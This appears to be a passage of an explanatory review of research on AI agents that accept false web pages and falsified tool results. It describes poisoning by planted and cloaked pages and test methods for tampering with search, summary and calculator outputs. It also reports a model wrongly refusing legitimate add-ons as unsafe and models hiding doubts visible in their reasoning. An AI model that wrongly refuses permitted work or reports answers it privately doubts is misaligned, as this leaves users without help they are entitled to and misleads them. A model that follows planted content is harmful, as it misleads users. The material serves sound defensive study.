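Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of false pages. When the pages were different but made the same recommendation, the success rate rose from 39 percent with one page to 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating the same authoritative-looking page two or three times made little difference. Moving three agreeing pages down the list also had no clear effect. They succeeded in 77.3 percent of cases at the top, 63.6 percent in the middle and 76.7 percent at the bottom, but with about 44 questions per position, the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. All of these results come from a single model.

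Giving more weight to several sources than to one is normally sensible. The mistake lies in treating the sources as independent, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true before anyone looks at the web. The odds are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that a page supporting the claim is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Finding one such page triples the odds. If three pages are independent, each of them triples the odds again:

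1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9, or 3 to 1

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75 percent. If the second and third pages just copied the first, then once the first page existed, they would exist whether or not the claim was true. They add no evidence, so the odds stay at 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One page, or three with one origin | 3 to 9 | 25% |
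| Two independent pages | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three independent pages | 27 to 9 | 75% |

Real cases often fall in between. If each copying site did a little checking and raised the odds by a fifth, the three pages together would give about 32 percent.

A page placed on purpose can be even weaker evidence than the table suggests. If a seller would have praised the supplement whether or not it worked, the praise is no evidence about whether it works. The probability stays at 10 percent after one such page or three, but a model that treats the three as independent reports would arrive at 75 percent.

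By the same reasoning, the review and the forum post should carry less weight when they cite the first page, because the citations show that they depend on it. Yet on average, pages that cited one another succeeded more often than pages that seemed independent. The chain of citing pages also included an authoritative-looking page, so the citations may not be the whole reason. Systems that write long research reports face the same problem with more sources.

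### Defences and false rejections

Chen and colleagues tried two changes on three of the more vulnerable models. The first was a system-prompt warning that ranked kinds of evidence, told the model to treat web content as potentially hostile and required two or three independent sources for a claim. The second was running the model inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant, with its standard instructions and a few adjustments for the test. The table gives the percentage of false recommendations.

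| Model | No defence | Warning prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

The warning helped all three models, but to different degrees. With it, hidden statements no longer fooled Gemini 3 Flash, and the success rate of seemingly independent pages fell from 72.7 to 54.5 percent. The warning did not help against pages that cited one another, whose success rate went from 65.9 to 68.2 percent. The requirement for two or three independent sources may explain part of this, because the false material supplied three pages, so a model could seem to meet the requirement while relying on a single promoter.

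OpenClaw lowered the overall rate for two of the models, but with Gemini 3 Flash it raised the success rate of a single authoritative-looking page from 27.3 to 59.1 percent. The researchers did not establish which part of OpenClaw was responsible. A company can't assume a set-up that protects one model will protect another.

Asking a model to review its own answer also seems unlikely to help. On consumer technology questions, models gave their own answers containing the false recommendation an average credibility rating of 0.61 out of 1, while GPT-5.4-mini, which had no information about the false pages, rated those answers 0.30.

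Chatbots that resist false pages can also wrongly reject real software. In a side test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini about installing add-ons for OpenClaw in ten situations with serious consequences, such as payroll. With only real search results, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its add-on system as fabricated or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases and never gave a useful answer, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a suitable answer every time. When the results included three false pages recommending an invented add-on, Claude refused in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the add-on in all ten and supplied the command to install it.

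GPT-5.4-mini had made a false recommendation in only 0.8 percent of the main cases. A plausible reason for the contrast is that it knew the established password managers from training but not the new add-ons, so for those it had to rely on the results. A low rate on familiar products may therefore be weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Ten cases are too few to estimate how often Claude rejects sound sources in general. Claude made no false rejections in three clean questions about another assistant, Hermes Agent, or in eight about ordinary developer tools. The stakes seemed to matter with OpenClaw, since the false rejections stopped when the researchers changed four of the situations so that the add-on could only read information. Even then, Claude usually failed to give a useful answer. The study also can't show whether the warning prompt made models doubt honest pages, because it did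 not count false rejections in its main test.

### Signs of a placed source

A reviewer who has found a false claim and a page that supports it can look for signs of a campaign, but none of these signs is proof, because each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher ranks itself first | Whether anyone without a stake agrees | A company may honestly prefer its own product |
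| Several pages appeared at almost the same time | The oldest version of the claim | Reporters often cover the same announcement |
| Pages share an unusual name, number or phrase | Where the detail first appeared | They may all quote a genuine study |
| Citations lead back to one page | Whether that page has evidence of its own | News about a study usually depends on the study |
| An event or institute appears nowhere else | Official records and older pages | Small organisations leave few traces |
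| The model received text that visitors can't see | The text in the tool's log | Some pages hide menus or accessibility labels |

A reader could have quickly identified Germain's page by the first sign, which is also common in ordinary marketing. Germain mentions a study, without naming it, in which ChatGPT answered around 44 percent of questions about the best product of some kind by citing a company that had ranked itself first on its own list.

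The last sign is that a page shows chatbots different text than it shows people, which a reviewer with only a browser will miss. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Google's rules prohibit showing search engines different content than users see in order to manipulate rankings, and the May 2026 update makes clear that this covers AI systems too. A cited page may look harmless in a browser while the developer's log contains something else, so a reviewer needs the text that the tool returned rather than a saved screenshot to settle the matter.

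A careful promoter can avoid most of these traces. Chen and colleagues removed repeated author names and clustered dates from their test pages so that models would respond to the claims rather than to signs of mass production. Three pages with different authors and dates may still come from one source. A better check is to look for evidence that the promoter could not have written, such as a regulator's register, an independent laboratory's results or, for a championship in South Dakota, a report by a local newspaper journalist who attended.

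## Testing whether a model accepts wrong results from its tools

A tester can let a tool run normally and change its result before the model reads it. The tester then knows which statement is false and can look for it in the answer. The tester doesn't have to publish a page and hope that a search returns it, as someone trying to get a chatbot to repeat a false claim would. The method also works for tools other than search, such as a calculator or a second model.

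*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 14 models and three tools. When a search returned a plausible falsehood, the models repeated it in about two thirds of runs on average.

### How to falsify a result

For the search test, the researchers used 418 questions from FreshQA, a public set that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The models wrote their own queries and could search repeatedly. Each search returned up to five real results, edited by GPT-5.6 Luna to replace the right answer with a false one and make the surrounding text fit. If no result mentioned the answer, Luna added the false answer to the most relevant result. Luna left the sites' names unchanged, so a false claim could appear to come from a reputable site.

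The researchers tested each question with a plausible, an unrelated and an invented false answer, each in a separate run. For the question about the German chancellor, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated answer was "11", the right answer to a different question, and the invented one was "Teslan Fengrave".

In the second test, the main model had to summarise three named documents. It never saw their text, but it could ask a second model for a summary of each. The researchers had prepared these five-sentence summaries in advance, with one main claim replaced by a false one. For example, the false summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, said the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention. Another version kept all the true claims and added a false one.

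The third tool was a code executor, which runs programs that the model writes. The models used it for 300 arithmetic problems. The programs ran correctly, but the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor. The factor was between 1.01 and 2 for plausible errors and between 2.01 and 101 for large ones. They also reversed the sign for half of the problems. If the right answer was 50 and the factor was 1.2, the model might see 60, 41.667, −60 or −41.667.

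### Adoption and override rates

The two main measures use the same count but cover different questions:

Adoption rate = runs whose final answer gives the planted falsehood ÷ runs in which the falsehood reached the model

Override rate = the same fraction, using only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool

Yang and colleagues asked each question three times without the tool and treated the model as knowing the answer if it answered correctly at least twice. The following small set is invented.

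| Question | Right answers without the tool | Did the falsehood reach the model? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 3 of 3 | Yes | True |
| First animal to orbit the Earth | 3 of 3 | Yes | Planted |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell | 2 of 3 | Yes | True |
| Linden Café's Sunday closing time | 0 of 3 | Yes | Planted |
| Price of the café's cinnamon buns | 0 of 3 | Yes | Planted |
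| Name of the café's owner | 1 of 3 | Yes | Abstained |
| Chemical symbol for gold | 3 of 3 | No, the model didn't search | True |

The model received the falsehood on six questions and repeated it in three answers, so the adoption rate is 3/6, or 50 percent. It could answer three of those six questions correctly on its own but got one of them wrong after receiving the falsehood, so the override rate is 1/3, or 33 percent. The question about gold doesn't count towards either rate.

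A high adoption rate isn't necessarily a fault, because tools are meant to supply what the model doesn't know, such as the price of the buns. The override rate is more worrying because it counts cases in which the model replaced a right answer with the tool's wrong one. A tester should also report accuracy, since both rates count an abstention or a different wrong answer as not adopting the falsehood.

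### Results for 14 models

The table gives averages for the 14 models, in percent.

| | Web search | Second model's summaries | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Adoption of plausible falsehoods | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
| Override by plausible falsehoods | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| Adoption of other falsehoods | 12.6 (unrelated), 36.9 (invented) | 27.3 (added claim) | 24.5 (large error) |

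Plausibility had some effect, since the models adopted unrelated search answers much less often than plausible ones. They adopted invented names more often than unrelated answers, probably because an unfamiliar name could belong to someone who has just taken office. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after a falsified search several answered Albert II, a monkey that had reached space earlier without orbiting.

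How well a model resisted one tool's errors did not reliably predict how well it resisted another's. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9 percent of the plausible code errors but 67.7 percent of the plausible search errors. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1 percent of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet it abandoned 49.1 percent of the answers it knew when given false output. A company that connects a model to several tools needs to test the model with each one.

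Some code errors were also easier to spot than others. As a group, the models adopted 56.3 percent of plausible errors when the sign was right and 14.7 percent when it was reversed. They adopted 13.0 percent of plausible errors in addition and 57.1 percent in logarithms, which are harder to check without a tool.

In another test, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts using a report from a second model. They adopted the report's false claim in 94.7 percent of cases, and the override rate was 91.9 percent. The override rate overstates the problem because some of the models' correct answers without the report must have been lucky guesses. They averaged 40.3 percent without it, on questions with four options.

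Errors can also compound when a task needs several tools. Six models had to get a fact from search or a second model and then use it in a calculation. Their accuracy was over 98 percent with correct results. When the researchers falsified the results of both steps, it fell to 19.8 percent with search and 26.2 percent with a second model.

### Stronger models and other tools

The researchers also ran the search test on four stronger models, using 90 of the questions once each.

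| Model | Correct without search | Falsehood reached the model | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 100.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 models, but they come from fewer questions and a looser test of a model's knowledge, which required only one right answer. They are also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 13.6 to 54.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate. Sonnet 5 has the highest adoption rate, but the falsehood reached it on only 60 percent of the questions. Across all 90 questions, Sonnet 5 repeated the falsehood 36 percent of the time and Grok 4.6 did so 49 percent of the time.

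The study did not cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and it would be risky to assume that they do better. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that stronger models deferred more to a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The stronger models adopted the tool's output even though they could have found better answers on their own.

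Tools that interpret images can cause the same kind of error. In *ToolGate* (2026), wrong output from such tools overturned a correct judgment in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9 percent. This is only a rough estimate of the override rate, because an AI model labeled which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of its labels differed on 35 percent of the cases.

### Noticing an error and repeating it

Models seldom tell users when they doubt a tool's result. Yang and colleagues found a warning in 4.2 percent of the answers that accepted false information from search results or code output. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without it the figure was 1.5 percent.

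A model can give a false tool result without a warning even when its reasoning contains doubts about that result. When two Qwen models adopted a false code result, their displayed reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9 percent of runs for the smaller model and 96.0 percent for the larger one. Some of these mentions may have concerned rounding or formatting. Stronger evidence is that the reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0 and 64.2 percent of those runs, respectively, even though the final answer gave the false one. Mentions of a conflict were much rarer for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may omit doubts.

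In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested what makes a model point out a problem. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In each test run, one tool call failed. The tool returned either an error message or a wrong result in the usual format, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs with an error message and 58.8 percent of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 percent of runs in which the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. Some of the apparent detections were therefore probably false alarms. If false alarms are equally likely whether or not a value is wrong, the models really noticed about 44 percent of the wrong values:

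(58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) = 0.44

The same correction gives 88 percent for error messages. A company that monitors only error messages will therefore miss the same failures its model is most likely to miss.

Kraishan counted only problems that a model mentioned in writing, so any that a model detected but didn't mention were missed. The study also used fairly old models (versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3), each with and without extended reasoning. The evidence on reasoning is mixed, so turning it on is not a dependable safeguard. In Kraishan's tests, the reasoning versions mentioned problems 9.3 percentage points less often, although they changed their next action more often. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that two Qwen models adopted plausible falsehoods less often with reasoning on, for all three tools.

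Other research has found that models continue after seeing a reason to stop. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks. The models should complete one task in each pair, while the other had a change that should make them stop or ask. When the change was a conflict between pieces of evidence, the models handled both tasks correctly in only 28 percent of pairs. In 74 percent of the cases where a model failed to stop for a problem of any kind that emerged during a task, a tool had already shown it the problem.

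### The same number from a tool and from a user

In a comparison of six models, Yang and colleagues found that the models adopted a false number from a code result in 40.2 percent of runs when the code executor returned it, but in only 1.8 percent when the user's message stated it. The source made little difference for false search results (75.4 percent from the tool and 77.4 percent from the user) or false summaries (39.0 and 36.7 percent).

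A model can ignore a number that a user mentions and do the arithmetic itself. In the executor runs, the system prompt told the model to solve the problem with the tool, and the model had written the program that seemed to produce the number. Both are reasons to trust the output, so the gap doesn't show that models generally trust tools more than people. When the model was given search results or summaries, whoever supplied them, it often had no other way to get the answer.

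A tester should make the tool itself return the false result. Pasting the result into the conversation is easier, but when the tool is a calculator, this could make a vulnerable model look almost perfectly safe.

### When deferring to a tool is reasonable

Calculators and code executors rarely make mistakes, so a model that disagrees with one should usually suspect itself. Suppose that an executor returns a wrong number once in 1,000 runs and that a model gets 85.3 percent of problems right on its own, the average in the test. If they disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the executor are:

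(0.999 × 0.147) ÷ (0.001 × 0.853) = about 172 to 1

This assumes that their errors are unrelated and that nothing else about the result looks wrong. A negative result for the sum of two positive numbers should make the model distrust the result, because no working executor would return it. The model can also test the executor on a sum with a known answer. In this experiment, a program that printed 2 + 2 would have exposed the fault, because the researchers changed every number in the output.

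Deferring to a tool also makes sense for facts that change. If a model's training data names one chancellor and a current search names another, the office has most likely changed hands since the model was trained. In the search test, the adoption rate for plausible falsehoods was 59.7 percent for facts that never change, 66.1 percent for slow-changing facts and 76.6 percent for fast-changing ones.

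That defence doesn't explain the override rate, which was on average about the same for facts that never change (53.9 percent) as for fast-changing ones (56.1 percent). A model should change its answer about Laika less readily than its answer about the chancellor, but these models mostly didn't.

Search still helps when its results are good. The six models in the comparison of tools and users averaged 52.7 percent on the questions without search and 94.2 percent with unaltered results. Training a model to distrust every search would undo much of that gain.

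### When a tool is worse than none

Whether a tool is worth using depends on how often it returns misleading results and how well the model does without it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared how models performed with good results, misleading results and no results, keeping the prompt and available actions the same. In the main test, models answered questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

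| Model | Good results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

The point at which the tool stops being worthwhile follows from these scores. If each question gets either good or misleading results, the break-even share of misleading ones is:

(good − none) ÷ (good − misleading)

The limit is 56 percent for Qwen2.5-7B (22.5 ÷ 40.1) and 21 percent for GPT-4o (13.1 ÷ 63.0). GPT-4o's limit is lower because it can answer more questions correctly on its own, so bad results can spoil more correct answers. The real share of bad results is probably well below either limit for most questions, but it could be higher for subjects with few good sources.

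The misleading results in this test were passages from the wrong pages, and they didn't always contain a false answer for the model to accept. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when given these passages, so it may often have run out of steps while looking for evidence it never found. A small calculator experiment comes closer to testing whether a model accepts an error. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83 percent of word problems with a working calculator, 52 percent with no feedback and 14 percent when the calculator's results were off by about 10 percent.

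Both models are old, but the study also shows the limits of filtering. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that repeated each query and rejected inconsistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected nearly all the misleading results when they were frequent, but scores improved only a little because the model then had to rely on its own weak knowledge. Rejecting a bad result helps only if the model can answer well without it or abstains.

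### Why models resist planted pages but accept falsified results

When Chen and colleagues replaced up to three of ten search results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the planted product in only 0.8 percent of cases. In the search test here, however, it adopted 72.0 percent of the plausible falsehoods. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did much worse in this test than in Chen and colleagues' test.

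The most likely reason is that the second test gave the model no true evidence. The researchers removed every form of the right answer they could detect from the results of every search, including from web addresses, and discarded any result that still contained one. A model that searched again got more falsified results. In the test with planted pages, the model could still read at least seven ordinary results and prefer their recommendations.

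Other experiments support this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one misleading result and then good ones, its score recovered to 39.1, above the 22.3 it scored with no results. Outdated answers were also uncommon in the frozen-retrieval test by Walters and colleagues, where the results always included the right page.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, added 770 false pages at a time to a collection of 72,039 real ones. Ten models resisted the false brands better when they could search and open pages than when they received a fixed set of results, but they were not consistently better at recognising false evidence. Access to real pages may therefore protect a model that can't tell which pages are false. The models were also worse at recognising false evidence when it looked better corroborated.

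Missing evidence is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-5.4-mini's override rate in the search test was 66.0 percent, so it abandoned many correct answers that it could otherwise give. The tasks also differed, because it is easier to accept that a former chancellor is in office than to recommend an unknown brand. And the false claims appeared under the names of real sites, which a promoter usually can't control.

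A direct test would keep the questions and falsehoods the same and put the falsehood in one, three or all five of the results. Until someone runs it, the 68.0 percent figure is best read as the adoption rate when every result contains the same falsehood. That can happen when an error has spread widely or when a tool returns only one result. The figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary searches mislead users.

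### Remedies and their cost

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the system prompt on six models. The "compare" instruction was to weigh the tool's result against what the model already knew. The "verify" instruction was to respond to a conflict with a substantially different search, request or calculation, and the "disclose" instruction was to explain any conflict to the user. The table gives the adoption rate for plausible falsehoods, followed by accuracy with correct results, in percent.

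| Prompt | Web search | Second model's summaries | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 75.4 / 94.2 | 39.0 / 68.1 | 40.2 / 99.8 |
| Compare | 67.6 / 90.9 | 29.3 / 63.7 | 31.2 / 100.0 |
| Verify | 70.0 / 94.2 | 35.2 / 69.9 | 30.4 / 99.9 |
| Disclose | 72.0 / 93.3 | 38.0 / 66.4 | 38.6 / 99.9 |

"Verify" is the best starting point because it lowered adoption with all three tools while barely reducing accuracy. It may work better in practice, since a second search in this test could never find the correct answer. "Compare" lowered adoption more for search and summaries, but it also made models reject correct results. With correct search results, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent under this prompt.

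The wording of such a prompt probably matters. Kraishan added a line asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and it made no measurable difference. "Verify" is more specific about what to do after finding a conflict. A second model could also check the result, but its verdict is another tool output that could be wrong.

Reliability labels had a small effect. When the prompt told models to consider the labels, they adopted 70.3 percent of search results marked "low" and 74.9 percent of those marked "high", compared with 75.4 percent of unmarked results. Without that instruction, the labels made no clear difference. The researchers labelled only falsified results, so the test can't show whether a "low" label would make models reject true ones.

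Further training didn't reliably help. The most consistent method trained three models on pairs of responses to a false result, rewarding the response that resisted it. This lowered adoption of false results by 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points, but also lowered accuracy with correct results by up to 1.7 points. Training two of the models to imitate successful answers made both less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B lost 11.0 points of accuracy and adopted false results 12.1 points more often, while Gemma-4-31B lost 7.2 points of accuracy but adopted fewer false results. The experiments were small, with only 327 pairs in the first method, so a company with far more data might do better.

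The researchers also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They measured how that activity differed after correct and false code results, then added some of the difference while the model worked on new problems. A mild dose lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of false results from 58 to 45 percent and left its accuracy with correct results at 100 percent. The strongest dose lowered adoption to 3 percent, but accuracy with correct results fell to 10 percent. On Gemma-4-31B, the mild dose lowered adoption of false results only from 28 to 25 percent, while the share of right answers when the code results were false fell from 17 to 7 percent.

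## Measuring how often deployed systems repeat false sources

Tests that give a model falsified results show how it reacts to a falsehood, but not how often its ordinary searches return one. To measure how often users receive errors caused by a chatbot's sources, researchers must audit the live product by asking it a sample of questions, checking the answers and counting those errors. Five audits published in 2026 each measured something close to this rate, but not the rate itself.

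### Choosing the questions

The questions should represent what people ask. A company can draw a random sample from its own logs, but outsiders need another source of questions, and their results apply only to questions like the ones they used. Xu and colleagues used searches that were trending on Google, of which 51.4 percent were about sport and 0.5 percent about health. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to four systems, including AI Overviews and ordinary Google Search. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, used 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy, a subject on which mistakes can be dangerous.

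An audit that samples trending searches will probably miss questions like the one about eating rocks. Popular subjects usually have plenty of coverage, so the sample will contain few data voids.

The auditor also has to decide whether to count a popular question once, as Google did in its 2024 figure for policy violations, or every time someone asks it. The choice made little difference for Xu and colleagues, who found that the cited pages supported 89.0 percent of claims when repeated searches counted each time and 89.1 percent when each distinct search had equal weight.

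AI Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of the trending searches, but for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. If 6 percent of the overviews contained a failure caused by a source, the rate across all the trending searches would be 0.8 percent. The auditor therefore has to specify whether a rate is per search or per answer.

Researchers need to save the cited pages at the same time as the answer. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48.2 percent of claims on climate, mainly because many of the searches were about the weather. The forecasts had changed by the time their software fetched the pages, often hours or days later.

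### Marking support and truth separately

The auditor checks each claim in the same way as when tracing a single wrong answer, but marks separately whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. Different people should give the two marks if possible, because someone who has just read a persuasive page may be too ready to believe it. A joke passed on as advice should fail on truth even if it contains no false statement.

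In an invented example, an auditor asks a chatbot 200 ordinary questions and marks the claim that answers each one. The chatbot declines to answer 5, and the other 195 answers fall into four groups.

| | True | False or unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by a cited page** | 158 | 12 |
| **Not supported by a cited page** | 16 | 9 |

Of the 200 answers, 12 (6 percent) are source-caused failures, meaning they are false or unsuitable but supported by their sources. An auditor who checked only for support would miss all 12 and flag 25 others, 16 of which are true. If the auditor checked only for truth, they would find all 21 false or unsuitable answers but couldn't tell which ones matched their sources.

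Two marks still don't prove that the page caused the error. Rerunning the 12 questions with the suspect pages removed would test that.

### How precise the rate is

Another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different number. A 95 percent interval shows how much uncertainty the sample leaves. If many auditors each drew a sample and calculated an interval, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson method, which works well for small percentages, gives these limits:

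(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.06), n is the number of questions (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. With 48 failures in 800 questions, the rate would still be 6 percent, but the interval would narrow to between 4.6 and 7.9 percent. With no failures in 200 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9 percent.

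The formula assumes the auditor drew the questions independently and at random. Asking 20 questions ten times each also produces 200 answers, but it covers far fewer subjects. Counting claims instead of questions creates a similar problem, because one bad page can make several claims wrong at once. The overviews Xu and colleagues collected averaged 12.9 claims each.

The interval also does not account for marking errors. If a reviewer wrongly marked 2 percent of the 158 sound answers as false, that would add about three failures to the 12. A second reviewer should therefore mark at least part of the sample without seeing the first reviewer's marks.

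### Why known falsehoods give no general rate

Some auditors ask chatbots about falsehoods they know are circulating. This is efficient, since 200 ordinary questions might not involve any of them. But the auditors chose these questions because bad pages about them exist, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often chatbots fail on other questions.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 25 percent of questions about known falsehoods. How much this adds to its overall failure rate depends on how often people ask such questions:

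- If 1 question in 1,000 concerns a known falsehood, these failures affect 0.025 percent of all questions.
- If 1 question in 50 does, they affect 0.5 percent.

The test result is 25 percent in both cases. It also leaves out every failure on other subjects, such as the café's opening hours. Such tests are better suited to comparing products on the same falsehoods.

### Whether cited pages support AI Overviews

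*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a May 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, is the largest of the five audits, but it checked only whether the cited pages supported the overviews' claims. Its 55,393 trending searches produced 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split the overviews into claims, compared 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages, and gave each claim one of five labels.

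| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0 percent of claims that count as unsupported. These unsupported claims were spread unevenly across the overviews. The pages supported every claim in 41.9 percent of the overviews the researchers could check, and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7 percent.

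Two people checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 98. In the other two cases, the model had labeled a claim as better supported than it was. A larger uncertainty comes from the social media pages that the researchers left out. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 percent.

The other 89 percent of claims, 87,204 in all, were supported by the pages, but nobody checked whether the pages were right, so this figure is not an accuracy rate. Most of the source-caused failures in the sample would be among these supported claims.

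Xu and colleagues describe source quality and fidelity as largely independent, but they give no figure for the relationship, and their results by subject suggest that the two may be linked. The five subjects with the highest share of supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) were all among the six with the most credible sources. Google may take more care over some of these subjects, which would improve both measures.

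### Accuracy on hard factual questions

Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, tested AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each overview contained the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

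Oumi ran the test once when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews and again after the switch to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the analysis covered 4,326 searches, and accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent. Webb also gives 91 percent for Gemini 3, but bases this on the 1,609 overviews Oumi could fully assess. On the 158 questions Oumi could compare across both models, accuracy rose from 89 to 94 percent, a difference of about eight answers, which could be due to chance.

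| Gemini 3 overviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Right answer, at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Wrong answer | 137 | 9% |

At most 9 percent of these overviews could have answered the question wrongly because of a bad source. The true share is probably lower, since that figure assumes a bad source was behind every wrong answer. Oumi marked both correctness and support, but neither Oumi nor Webb reported how many of the 137 wrong answers had support, which is the number needed to identify source-caused failures. About half of the claims in the wrong overviews had support, though some of those may have been true statements surrounding the wrong answer. Oumi also didn't check whether any extra facts in the overviews were true.

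Google objected to the AI grader and to the question set. In a statement to The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026), it called SimpleQA an old benchmark "known for being full of errors" and argued that the questions don't reflect real searches.

Errors in the answer key matter, but they would mostly make accurate overviews look wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3 percent of each other on SimpleQA and on a smaller set whose answers Google has checked. The complaint about the grader is more serious for support than for accuracy, since comparing a text with a known answer is fairly easy. Webb describes a hand check of HallOumi's judgments that found few errors but covered only 25 accurate overviews, and Oumi has a commercial interest in showing that its model works.

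Google's point about real searches is the strongest, and checking the answer key doesn't address it. SimpleQA questions are harder than most searches, which should raise the error rate. But each has one settled answer that few people have a reason to publish false pages about, which should lower it. So the error rate on ordinary searches could be higher or lower than 9 percent.

### Foreign propaganda in chatbots and search summaries

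NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that the broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one such as "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?"

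In mid-July, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with web access. They also collected ordinary search results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and AI summaries from the first three.

NPR judged each answer by whether it began by correcting the falsehood, accurately analysed the premise or sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three was a "debunk", one that did none was a "fail", and anything in between was "muddled".

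The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time on average. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, all six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed it. Search summaries debunked a smaller majority of the falsehoods. Google's did so most of the time, Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

The result for Bing is imprecise because Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of the 30 questions. If 8 of 14 summaries had failed, the 95 percent interval would run from 33 to 79 percent. The search engines also summarised different questions, which may explain part of the gap between them. The chatbots' 180 answers are a larger sample, but they concern only 15 stories.

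NPR then compared the AI answers with ordinary search results. For this comparison, it counted an AI answer as a failure only if the answer did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the results pages, and the summaries failed more often. The comparison favours ordinary search, because a page passed if it had a single sound link, even one that a user might not click. This bias strengthens the evidence that the chatbots did better than ordinary search and weakens the evidence that the summaries did worse.

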